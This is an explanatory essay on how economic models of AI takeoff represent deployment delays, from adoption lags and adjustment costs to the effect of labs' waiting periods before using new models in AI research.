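Separate adoption curves add the most variables to the model. With 100 groups of tasks and three production functions, the program has to update 300 adoption shares at every step. If all tasks follow the same curve whatever happens later, the program can instead calculate D from the stored history of A. This doesn't work if firms adopt faster when, for example, the price of AI falls. A capability-dependent lag also needs stored history and a rule for what happens when new systems overtake old ones.

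A modern computer should handle any of these methods easily, even over the 10,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation. Choosing a plausible range for each new parameter is harder. A fixed lag or catch-up adds one parameter per production function, the Bass curve adds two, and a falling lag adds at least two.

Catch-up is also the easiest to study without a computer. It adds an ordinary differential equation, so economists can often use algebra to work out whether a feedback loop will grow or die away. A fixed lag makes this much harder, because the future then depends on a stretch of the past as well as the present.

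### RAND's model of two competing economies

Sytsma's model uses catch-up in this way. It represents a leading and a following bloc of countries to examine when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes permanent economic dominance. In the model, AI can do any work that people can. If a bloc has *a* AI workers per person, each η times as productive as a human, it has 1 + η*a* times as much effective labour as it would without AI. With two AI workers per person, each four times as productive as a human, it has nine times as much.

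Sytsma calls the logarithm of this factor deployment intensity and tracks it separately from the quality of the technology. The model follows the logarithmic gaps between the two blocs in technology (x), deployment (z), hardware (h) and income per person (y).

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + r·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

(Sytsma writes ρ for r, but ρ already stands for something else in Davidson's model.)

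The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's temporary head starts, which last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. On its own, a gap shrinks if its λ is negative and grows if its λ is positive. Better technology leads to more deployment at the rate r, and higher income pays for more hardware at the rate μ. If the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, the shortage of chips narrows the deployment gap at the rate τ.

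The parameter β represents learning from use. The more AI a bloc deploys, the more experience and data it gains for improving the technology, but deployed AI counts only if the bloc has the hardware to run it. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model leaves out this effect because it does not model data. If learning from use is important, a deployment delay slows AI progress more than that model would show, even if it included an explicit lag.

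Without a head start or a chip shortage, the deployment equation is a form of gradual catch-up:

dz/dt = (m·x − z)/T, where T = −1/λz and m = −r/λz

The deployment gap moves towards m times the technology gap. Sytsma bases λz on the smartphone figure and varies it between −0.36 and −0.09, so T ranges from 2.8 to 11 years.

Even if the technology gap would shrink on its own, it can grow because deployment and learning reinforce each other. With plenty of hardware, this happens if

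β·r > λx·λz

For example, if both gaps would fade at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so values of β and r above 0.2 are enough.

In terms of m and T, the condition becomes β·m > −λx, which does not depend on the adoption time T. So if slower adoption leads to the same deployment in the end, it slows a lead's growth but can't turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. With β = 0.5, m = 1 and λx = −0.2, the lead eventually doubles every 3.3 years if T is one year, and every 6 years if T is five.

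Sytsma similarly finds that, with plenty of hardware, slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop a technology gap that is already growing. In one version of the model, capital adjusts immediately. In the other, the capital gap k follows the income gap y through another catch-up equation, dk/dt = δ(y − k), where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, 7 to 12% a year.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in only 20 to 24% of simulations, depending on the head start and the speed of capital. The leader became a hundred times richer than the follower in 39 to 62%. With a six-month head start, this happened in 53% of simulations with fast capital and 45% of those with slow capital.

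Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had technology that improved itself (a positive λx). In another 80 runs, the leader's income paid for hardware, which allowed more deployment and learning. Deployment and learning alone produced the gap in only two runs, because a shortage of hardware usually limits the growth of deployment.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One policy package mainly restricts where the leader can deploy its AI, for example through procurement rules and technical standards in other countries. At medium strength, it reduces r by 20% and β by 10% and makes the deployment gap fade slightly faster. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 14.5% of the runs without self-improving technology, but in only 0.6% of the runs with it, where AI progress did not depend on deployment. A broader package, which also restricts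 hardware and slows the technology itself, prevented that gap in 67.5% of the runs without self-improving technology and 6.2% of the runs with it.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma draws the parameters. He draws λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so technology improves itself in about five eighths of the runs, which in this model is enough to make the gap grow. β and r range from zero to one because there are no data to narrow them. The smartphone figure is also a weak basis for λz, since it measures how fast people bought a product, not how fast one bloc's lead in deployment fades. The algebraic conditions are more reliable because they hold for any parameter values, but they depend on the model's simple equations and its assumption that AI can replace people in all work. In Davidson's model, by contrast, a few tasks that firms have not yet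 handed over to AI can hold back the whole economy.

The model tracks only gaps, so it can't forecast when firms will use AI for a given share of their work. To do that, it would need separate deployment levels for each bloc and a lag that changes as AI improves. In the current version, λz stays constant throughout each run unless the follower intervenes.

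## Models in which delays follow from costs and investment

A modeller who adds a fixed lag or an adoption curve has to choose how long the delay lasts. The modeller can instead specify what it costs to build, install and run AI, and let the model calculate when using it becomes worthwhile. The factory owners who kept their steam engines until the 1920s made a similar calculation.

The advantage of this method is that the delay responds to circumstances. If AI becomes cheaper or more valuable, firms in the model adopt it sooner, whereas a fixed lag stays the same until the modeller changes it. But a model can only produce delays whose causes it includes, and each existing model includes only a few causes.

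### GATE and the price of building quickly

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), uses the effective FLOP gap from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model but treats investment differently. Davidson's investors follow set rules, such as spending more once they recognise AI's potential, whereas GATE has a single hypothetical decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. Each year, the planner divides world output between consumption, AI chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software, and splits computing power between training and running AI. The planner looks decades ahead and chooses the plan that maximises the value of people's consumption over time.

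If chips and factories always cost the same, the planner could buy ten years' worth at once. Adjustment costs, which rise with the speed of change, prevent this. For ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, the formula is

amount paid = k + a·k²/(2K)

where K is the existing stock, k is the capital added in a year, and a is a timescale, by default one year. The price per unit is therefore 1 + a·g/2 times the normal price, where g = k/K is the addition as a share of the stock.

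The formula for chips is steeper:

price relative to normal = [(1 + a·g)^χ − 1]/(χ·a·g)

Here the default timescale a is two years and the exponent χ (chi) is 4. The table shows the resulting prices.

| Added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Chips, times the normal price | Other capital, times the normal price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.25 |
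| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |

Doubling the world's computing power costs the planner ten times the normal price if done within one year, less than four times over two years, and about twice over four (measuring annual growth, g, against the original stock for simplicity). The planner weighs the saving from going slower against the benefit of having the chips sooner, and usually spreads the purchase over several years, so the model produces a delay without one being specified.

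The evidence for these defaults is thin. The two-year timescale for chips comes from a sample of 635 chip factories, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent of 4 reflects a guess that chip production is much harder to expand than other industries. For other capital, a study of British data found a timescale of one to three years, and other estimates range from 0.1 to 10. The parameter table in *GATE* seems to contain a mistake. It gives the loss from investing 100% of the capital stock in a year as around 70%, but by the formula 73% of the investment turns into capital and 27% is lost.

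### Running costs, displaced workers and doubtful investors

In GATE, AI can also become capable of a task before there are enough chips to use it widely. By default, an AI that replaces one worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The model starts with 10^28 operations a year for running AI. That is enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest.

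AI can also do tasks somewhat beyond its training by running for longer, but if the training run was ten times too small for a task, the AI needs 100 times as much computing power to do it. The first AI that can do a hard task may therefore be far too expensive to replace many people, so the planner has to wait for more chips, better algorithms or a larger training run. The Full Takeoff Model treats a shortage of computing power similarly.

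GATE offers two extreme cases for workers whose tasks AI takes over. In the default case, they all move to the remaining tasks immediately. In the other, they never work again, so the remaining tasks gain no workers.

Whether displaced workers move to other tasks can make a large difference to output. Suppose AI can supply unlimited labour for a share x of tasks and the stock of other capital stays the same. With GATE's default values, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x)^1.65 if displaced workers move and 1/(1 − x) if they don't. The factors are 2.3 and 1.7 for 40% of tasks, and 14 and 5 for 80%. Neither case includes a retraining delay, because workers change jobs either at once or never. The truth is presumably in between, so the gap between the two results limits how much retraining could matter.

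An optional part of the model makes the planner unsure how far AI can go. For example, the planner might give a 50% chance that AI will eventually do all tasks and a 50% chance that it will never do more than 30% of them. The two cases look identical until AI reaches 30%, so the planner invests cautiously. If AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the pessimistic case and invests more. This gives a reason for the delay in investment that the Full Takeoff Model represents with a wake-up date. However, the planner learns from what AI can do, regardless of whether firms have earned anything from it.

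Another optional part makes the planner underestimate the returns to AI research, because real companies capture only some of the benefits of their discoveries.

### What the frictions change

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the default version of GATE with one that includes doubtful investors, undervalued research and displaced workers who never find new work. In the default version, world output may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once AI can do about 50 to 70%. With all three frictions, growth is about 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30% a year around the point where AI can do all tasks.

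The 12% doesn't isolate the effect of any single friction, and it doesn't measure the effect of adjustment costs, because both versions include them. The assumptions about frictions are quite pessimistic in one respect, since no displaced worker ever finds another job, and quite optimistic in others.

Comparison with reality suggests that the model omits something important. In the default version, the recommended investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output, and predicted growth in 2027 was 23%, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Adding undervalued research to the model barely changed the initial investment. Adding doubtful investors reduced it to about 15% of world output, still far more than actual spending. Potlogea and Ho are not sure what explains the remaining gap, but they suggest expectations of regulation, the cost of automating physical work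 and investors' psychology, among other things.

A deployment delay might explain part of it. If consumption grows by 20% a year, people will value an extra dollar in three years much less than a dollar today, because they will be much richer by then. With GATE's default preferences, the planner would discount future income at about 5% + 1.45 × 20% = 34% a year, so a three-year delay before AI earned anything would reduce the value of an investment by almost two thirds.

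GATE has no such delay. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that it does not explicitly model the spread of technology through the economy. Once AI can do a task and there are enough chips, it starts work, with no time for firms to test it, connect it to their records, redesign jobs or get a regulator's approval. The model also leaves out the following:

- **Robots.** Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, acknowledges the assumption that software alone can replace people in all work, including physical work.
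- **Decisions to hold AI back.** A laboratory might delay a release for commercial reasons, and governments might forbid AI to do the work of a judge or lawyer.
- **Short delays.** The standard version calculates in steps of a year, so a delay of a few months would be hard to represent even if somebody added it.

GATE's adjustment costs therefore cover the production of equipment but none of the work of fitting AI into an organisation.

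In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model but called some of its assumptions, including those about adjustment costs, controversial. He also asked why the formula for capital has the form it does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model for Epoch AI, could not tell whether AI in the model could speed up the construction of chip factories. As far as he could see, the model made "fatal assumptions" on this and related questions, which amounted to ignoring superhuman performance.

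Greenblatt's objection matters a great deal for the results. The two-year timescale comes from factories that people built, and GATE keeps it constant however good AI becomes. If robots and AI engineers cut it to six months, doubling the stock of chips in a year would cost about twice the normal price instead of ten times. GATE calculates its delays, but like a model with a fixed lag, it relies on a fixed number that might change during takeoff.

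### How fast an automated economy can build itself

Records of how industries produce things give a more direct estimate of the speed of investment. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses them in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI and robots can already do all work, but that production methods otherwise stay the same. Growth then depends on how fast factories, mines and power stations can produce more factories, mines and power stations.

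A one-industry example shows the calculation. Suppose an industry makes machines worth $1 million a year and uses up $300,000 of them as materials and energy. It needs equipment worth $1 million, 10% of which wears out each year. After it replaces the $100,000 of worn-out equipment, $600,000 of new machines are left. If it uses them all to expand, it grows at 60% a year.

Binder does the same for 398 American industries at once, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others. The next table adds his assumptions one after another, with factories running the same hours as they do now.

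| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Buildings take 6 months to become useful, equipment takes 1 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. If all factories ran around the clock, the final doubling time would fall to 2.2 years.

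The construction lags are explicit delays inside a model of costs, and they do more damage when the economy grows faster. In an economy that grows at 5% a year, a power station left unfinished for two years costs its owner about 10% in lost returns. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same capital could have more than quadrupled in that time. With factories running around the clock and other lags at zero, a two-year lag for buildings reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. The details of the lags seem to matter less, since giving each industry its own lag in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* changed the growth rate only from 0.63 to 0.68.

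These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy does not have. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and metals would have to rise from 0.6% to almost 7%. Binder finds that the United States would need several years to make this change.

A simpler calculation suggests why. Suppose investors start an automated sector and put a share s of today's output Y into it each year. The sector reinvests everything it produces, so its capital K grows according to

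dK/dt = r·K + s·Y

where r is the rate at which it can reproduce itself. If it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, total output has doubled after

ln(1 + r·c/s)/r years.

With r = 0.56, c = 3 and s = 10%, the first doubling takes 5.1 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. The first takes longest because the sector is initially so small that even very fast growth adds little to the whole economy. A smaller initial investment delays the first doubling less than one might expect. If investors put in 1% of output instead of 10%, it takes 9.2 years, about four years longer.

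The rebuilding would take several years even if every firm adopted AI on the first day. It could come on top of a deployment delay, although investors who foresaw full automation could start building earlier. In Davidson's simulation, the median doubling time for world output is 0.7 years when full automation is still a year away, which would be impossible in Binder's model. The models differ because Davidson lets AI get much more out of existing equipment. In Binder's tables, extra workers without extra machines add nothing, except by keeping the existing machines running for longer. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on the industry, since more thinking could help a design office enormously but an aluminium smelter much less.

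### Falling costs and late adopters

Coefficient Giving also published a technical note that derives a delay from prices. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, asks how far poor countries will fall behind if rich ones adopt AI first. In his model, a firm hands a task over to a machine as soon as the machine does it more cheaply than a person. The cost of the machine is

ω·κ·e^(−λt)

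where κ (kappa) is the difficulty of the task, λ (lambda) is the rate at which machine costs fall, and ω (omega) covers everything that makes machines more expensive or less useful in a particular country, such as tariffs, power cuts or a shortage of engineers. If c is what people cost for the same work, the firm switches when

κ ≤ (c/ω)·e^(λt)

As machines get cheaper, the right-hand side rises and firms automate harder tasks. If most tasks are of medium difficulty and few are very easy or very hard, the share of automated tasks follows an S-curve, with falling costs causing the takeoff.

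The lag comes from the same falling costs. Suppose a task costs $20 when a person does it and $80 when a machine does it, and machine costs halve every three years. After two halvings, or six years, firms switch. In a poorer country, a person does the task for $4 and the machine costs $160, so the machine is 40 times as expensive as the person. Firms there need 5.3 halvings, or 16 years. The poorer country is ten years behind, and the lag is the same for every task, however difficult. In general,

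lag = halving time × log₂(how many times worse the machine-to-labour cost ratio is)

which is 3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 years in this case.

Latham-Proença's central estimate is ten years, based mainly on historical data from Comin and Mestieri. In that data, slow countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively. The formula also gives ten years if machines are at a tenfold cost disadvantage, but he has no direct estimate of that disadvantage, so this result only weakly supports his estimate.

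In his central scenario, growth in rich countries rises from 2% to 18% a year over a 15-year takeoff. A poorer country that gets the same 16-percentage-point boost ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay, since e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5. The 18% comes from a scenario by other economists, and the 15 years is his rough judgement, so the fivefold gap illustrates how much income a country could lose to a delay if growth were that fast.

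The lag in this model runs from adoption in rich countries to adoption in poor ones, so it is not a deployment delay. But the formula also works for two firms in the same country. If AI is four times as expensive relative to labour at a small clinic as at a large hospital, perhaps because the clinic's records are on paper, the clinic adopts it once costs have halved twice more after the hospital's adoption. That takes six years if costs halve every three years and two years if they halve every year.

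The model's most useful result for anyone adding delays to a forecast is that the length of the takeoff and the length of the lag are both inversely proportional to the speed at which costs fall. If costs fall twice as fast, both are half as long. A forecaster who combines a two-year takeoff with a ten-year lag therefore needs a reason why the lag did not shrink too. Latham-Proença considers a fast takeoff with a long lag internally strained. Laws or a shortage of electricity could justify the combination, but his formula does not include them.

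### The cost of fitting AI into a firm

In Latham-Proença's model, firms compare only the cost of doing a task once. Real firms also pay to set the AI up, and for a small firm this can be the larger expense. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this cost for computer vision and found that, at the prices of the time, automation was worthwhile for only 23% of the wages that American firms paid for tasks computer vision could do.

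"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery in which checking ingredients takes 6% of the bakers' time. With five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, a system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year. That is much less than it would cost to develop and maintain a system for one bakery.

Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $100,000 to customise a system that lasts five years, and $10,000 a year to run it. The bakery would pay $30,000 a year to save $14,000. If the total cost falls by 20% a year, the bakery would delay adoption for a little over three years, until the system becomes worthwhile. For a chain of 100 such bakeries that can share one system, customisation costs $200 per bakery per year, so the chain can adopt it today. A model with a fixed setup cost would produce this difference between large and small firms automatically, but a single average lag would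 leave it out.

Adoption statistics do not separate deployment delays from waiting for the price to fall, which is a problem for anyone who uses these statistics to estimate a lag.

The 23% estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it was based on the assumption that a firm would have to collect pictures and train a system for each use. General-purpose models can interpret images without such training, so their developers can spread the cost of a model over millions of customers. AI agents can do much of the remaining setup. The cost of customisation has probably fallen a lot for tasks that need only a computer. But a bakery would still have to install cameras and decide what to do when the AI is wrong.

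The other large expense is changing how people work, which economic statistics mostly leave out. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains the consequences. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It buys an AI system, and ten employees spend a year redesigning procedures around it. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. With the new procedures, the same 100 people then produce $11 million a year. On a graph, productivity dips and then rises above its old level, roughly forming a J.

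Part of the dip is a measurement error, because the ten employees produced valuable new procedures that statisticians don't count as output. Later, statisticians overstate productivity growth by attributing all the extra output to it, although some of that output is the return on the earlier investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used the stock-market value of firms to estimate the hidden investment that accompanies computers and software, and concluded that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

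The delay here is between using AI and benefiting from it, so it can continue after surveys show that most firms have adopted AI. This delay might explain why most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity, although their light use of AI would explain it just as well. A dip in productivity is weak evidence of future gains unless we can see that firms are investing in new ways of working, because a technology that never produces gains would also start with a dip.

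A modeller could use this idea to fill the main gap in GATE by treating reorganised work as another kind of capital, alongside chips and machines, with its own adjustment cost. Firms would then reorganise faster the more valuable AI was, so the deployment delay would get shorter as AI improved without anyone having to specify by how much. The adjustment cost would be hard to choose because, while chip factories have construction dates, few firms record how much they spend on changing their procedures.

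### Slow growth without slow adoption

Growth can also be slow in a model with no adoption delay. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), firms switch from people to machines when the costs are equal, which is nearly the same rule as in Latham-Proença. Automation speeds up growth for at least the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

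The tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, hold output back because machines improve quickly and people slowly. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which all tasks are eventually automated and growth explodes, and one in which a few tasks never are. The results of the two versions were very similar for the first 75 years.

GATE has weak links too, since its default value of ρ is −0.65, slightly lower than Davidson's, but it predicts very fast growth within a few years. A major difference from Jones and Tonetti's model is the speed of automation. In GATE, AI learns new tasks as fast as computing power grows. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to American economic history, so their AI continues a process that took decades to automate farms and car factories. If AI learns tasks much faster than earlier machines replaced people, their forecast is too low.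 They also call their numbers very preliminary, because they used ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks had been automated in the past.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm that switches from people to machines when the two cost the same saves nothing at first. It gains only as the machines keep improving, so a short delay costs little if they improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved by at least five percentage points a year more than people. At five points, if wages and the price of machines stay the same, a firm that is three years late in switching will be paying 16% more for the task than it needs to. If AI's costs halve every year, the firm will be paying eight times as much as it needs to. Short delays may therefore matter a great deal for AI even if they mattered little for tractors.

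Long delays substantially reduce productivity growth in either case. When Jones and Tonetti recalculated US economic history as if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, almost all productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 disappeared.

Either deployment delays or weak links could explain slow growth in the next few years, but they would affect individual firms differently. If delays are the cause, firms that adopt AI early and thoroughly should pull far ahead of their competitors, because they use AI abilities that the others don't. Early adopters should gain only modestly if the cause is weak links, since the tasks that AI can't do hold them back as well.

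## Delays inside AI research and delays in the wider economy

AI laboratories are usually the first to use the AI they develop, and their speed of adoption affects AI progress far more than anyone else's. A model with one delay for the whole economy cannot represent this difference. Forecasts of AI capability depend mostly on delays in AI research and chip production, while forecasts of output and employment depend mostly on delays in hospitals, shops, banks and government offices.

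AI research is such a small part of the economy that its delays barely affect an economy-wide average. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put annual spending at about $20 billion for AI software research and $100 billion for hardware research, together about 0.12% of world output. If these researchers start using a new AI system after one month and everyone else takes five years, the average delay, weighted by spending, is only two days short of five years. A model that applies this average to every sector will therefore delay the system's use in AI research by almost five years too long. Applying the one-month delay to every sector would be just as wrong, because it would assume that hospitals, for example, could reorganise within weeks.

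Even without delays, sectors would also automate at different times, since AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Davidson's conservative guess is that by the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the general economy, it will have automated 20% of the cognitive work in AI research and made that research about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive guess is that it will have automated 40% of that work and made the research 1.8 times as fast.

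In 2023, Davidson guessed that deployment in the general economy would take about ten years, compared with three for capability. His guess assumes that AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Within AI research, he expected deployment to follow capability closely.

### Are delays in AI research short?

Davidson expected short delays in AI research because researchers don't deal with outside customers, they face less regulation, and laboratories have strong incentives to use their own AI.

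A laboratory can use AI for most everyday research, such as rewriting its training code, without asking a client, a patient or an insurer. An engineer whose work AI takes over can usually turn to another part of the same project, whereas a lorry driver may need a new occupation. Chip production is less flexible because its supply chain is too complex to expand quickly. Davidson notes that new recruits may also need years before they can contribute to the most advanced work.

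AI research may also depend on the use of AI in the outside world. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Tom Reed's argument that in most fields other than programming, the data for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If that is right, slow adoption in hospitals also slows AI's progress in medicine.

The post's own model covers a related skill, judging whether an improvement on a laboratory's tests will be useful in practice. If AI improves at this as fast as it does at other research judgements, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. The slower speed is an assumption, but the twenty-month difference suggests how much could depend on feedback that laboratories can't produce by themselves.

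The point about regulation may soon be out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He wants developers to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A law firm could then in principle use a new model before the developer's own researchers could. This is only a proposal so far, but the faster laboratories can put AI to work on AI research, the more reason there is to regulate that use first.

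The incentives are as strong as Davidson expected. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind now control part of its computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. But incentives only shorten the part of the delay that comes from reluctance. Employees still have to check what the agents do, which had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a laboratory that worries about safety may delay deployment on purpose.

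### What the laboratories reported in 2026

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, Google DeepMind looked for signs that such heavy use of AI in laboratories was speeding up AI progress, and found no significant speed-up. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. According to the news site Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

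AI can write most of the code without speeding up progress much. If people take part in 88% of the changes, AI makes only 12% of them alone. The 1/(1 − x) rule for automated tasks then gives a gain of only 14%, which would be hard to spot in an index that rises anyway. The true gain could be larger, because a person who used to spend a day on a change may now spend ten minutes on it, or smaller, because code is only part of research.

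Much of the human work that remains in AI research is probably there because models cannot yet do it, not because deployment is delayed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even though the models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. Laboratories therefore still need people for this kind of research, even if they are willing to automate it.

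Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

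The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Even a doubling is far less than the eightfold increase in code, so a forecaster who measured AI's contribution by the amount of code would greatly overestimate it.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit than his laboratory's October report had. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article also reports that he thinks full self-improvement, without people, is far away.

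Both accounts could be true. AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, for example because the remaining research problems were harder. But the October index is better evidence for forecasting the pace of progress than a remark in an interview. Neither the index nor METR's estimate measures how long laboratories wait before using a new model, so the length of the delay in AI research remains largely a matter of judgement.

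### What a wait or a postponed training run costs

Anthropic has also committed to a delay of known length, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström considers this promise hopelessly inadequate. Amodei also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January, though smaller-scale research continues.

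These measures delay different things. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag of X months as a rule requiring laboratories to use models X months old for AI research. The 14-day wait is such a lag and applies to every new frontier model, whereas postponing the training run delays only one model.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of delays inside AI research and delays in the wider economy. Lifland (2026) gives the results, as medians of wide distributions, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how much such a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

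| Measure | Milestone | Postponed by | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
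| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The six-week training delay therefore costs much less time than it lasts, whereas the 14-day wait can cost more than twice its length.

The training delay costs so little because research doesn't stop. Anthropic's researchers keep their existing models, go on testing ideas at a smaller scale and can use what they learn when the large run finally starts. New chips also keep arriving, since the AI Futures Project's model takes the growth of computing power as given. All that the laboratory loses is the extra help that the new model would have provided during those six weeks. In simplified form,

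time lost = length of the delay × share of research speed lost during it.

If the new AI model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days, which is within Lifland's range. If it would have doubled the speed, the setback would be three weeks. If all research had stopped, the setback would be the full six weeks. The result of two to three days depends on assuming that a single training run speeds up research only a little. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

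A wait that applies to every model has a small cost each day, and these costs add up. With a wait of L days, researchers always work with AI that is L days out of date, so they lose whatever speed AI's improvement over those L days would have given them. That is little when AI improves slowly and a lot when it improves quickly. Adding up the losses gives the approximate formula

total time lost ≈ L × ln(how many times faster AI has made research since the wait began).

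With a 14-day wait, the loss is 14 days once AI has made research 2.7 times faster, 28 days at 7.4 times and 37 days at 14 times. The formula is too simple to reproduce the AI Futures Project's model, but it explains why the same wait causes a larger loss by the time of superintelligence than by the time AI automates AI research. The formula becomes less accurate for longer waits. For a 60-day wait and a 14-fold speed-up, it gives 158 days, compared with 126 in Gould and Bostock's simulation.

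Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait are somewhat generous, because he assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment and may not keep it throughout takeoff.

Limiting the chips that laboratories can use for research would have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. The cap would slow research every day, whichever model the researchers used.

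Delays for customers may not affect AI progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory divides a committed stock of computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive later if the laboratory expands safety research with computing power taken from capability research, but not if it takes the computing power from customers. The latter result depends on the stock being committed in advance. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, slow deployment in the general economy eventually slows AI progress because it leaves less money for chips and training.

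A two-month delay somewhere in AI development could therefore postpone the outcome by anywhere from zero to several months. A modeller needs to know which step the delay holds up, whether it recurs with every new model, and how much work continues in the meantime.

### How AI's impact could arrive suddenly

Long delays in the wider economy could end suddenly. Davidson describes two ways this could happen. Laboratories might keep their best AI for their own research and release it later, or very capable AI might remove the barriers to its own use.

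A laboratory might keep its best systems to itself if it gained more from faster research than from sales. It would lose this reason once AI's help no longer sped up progress much, perhaps after it had developed superhuman AI. The laboratory could then release a system far better than any its customers had used.

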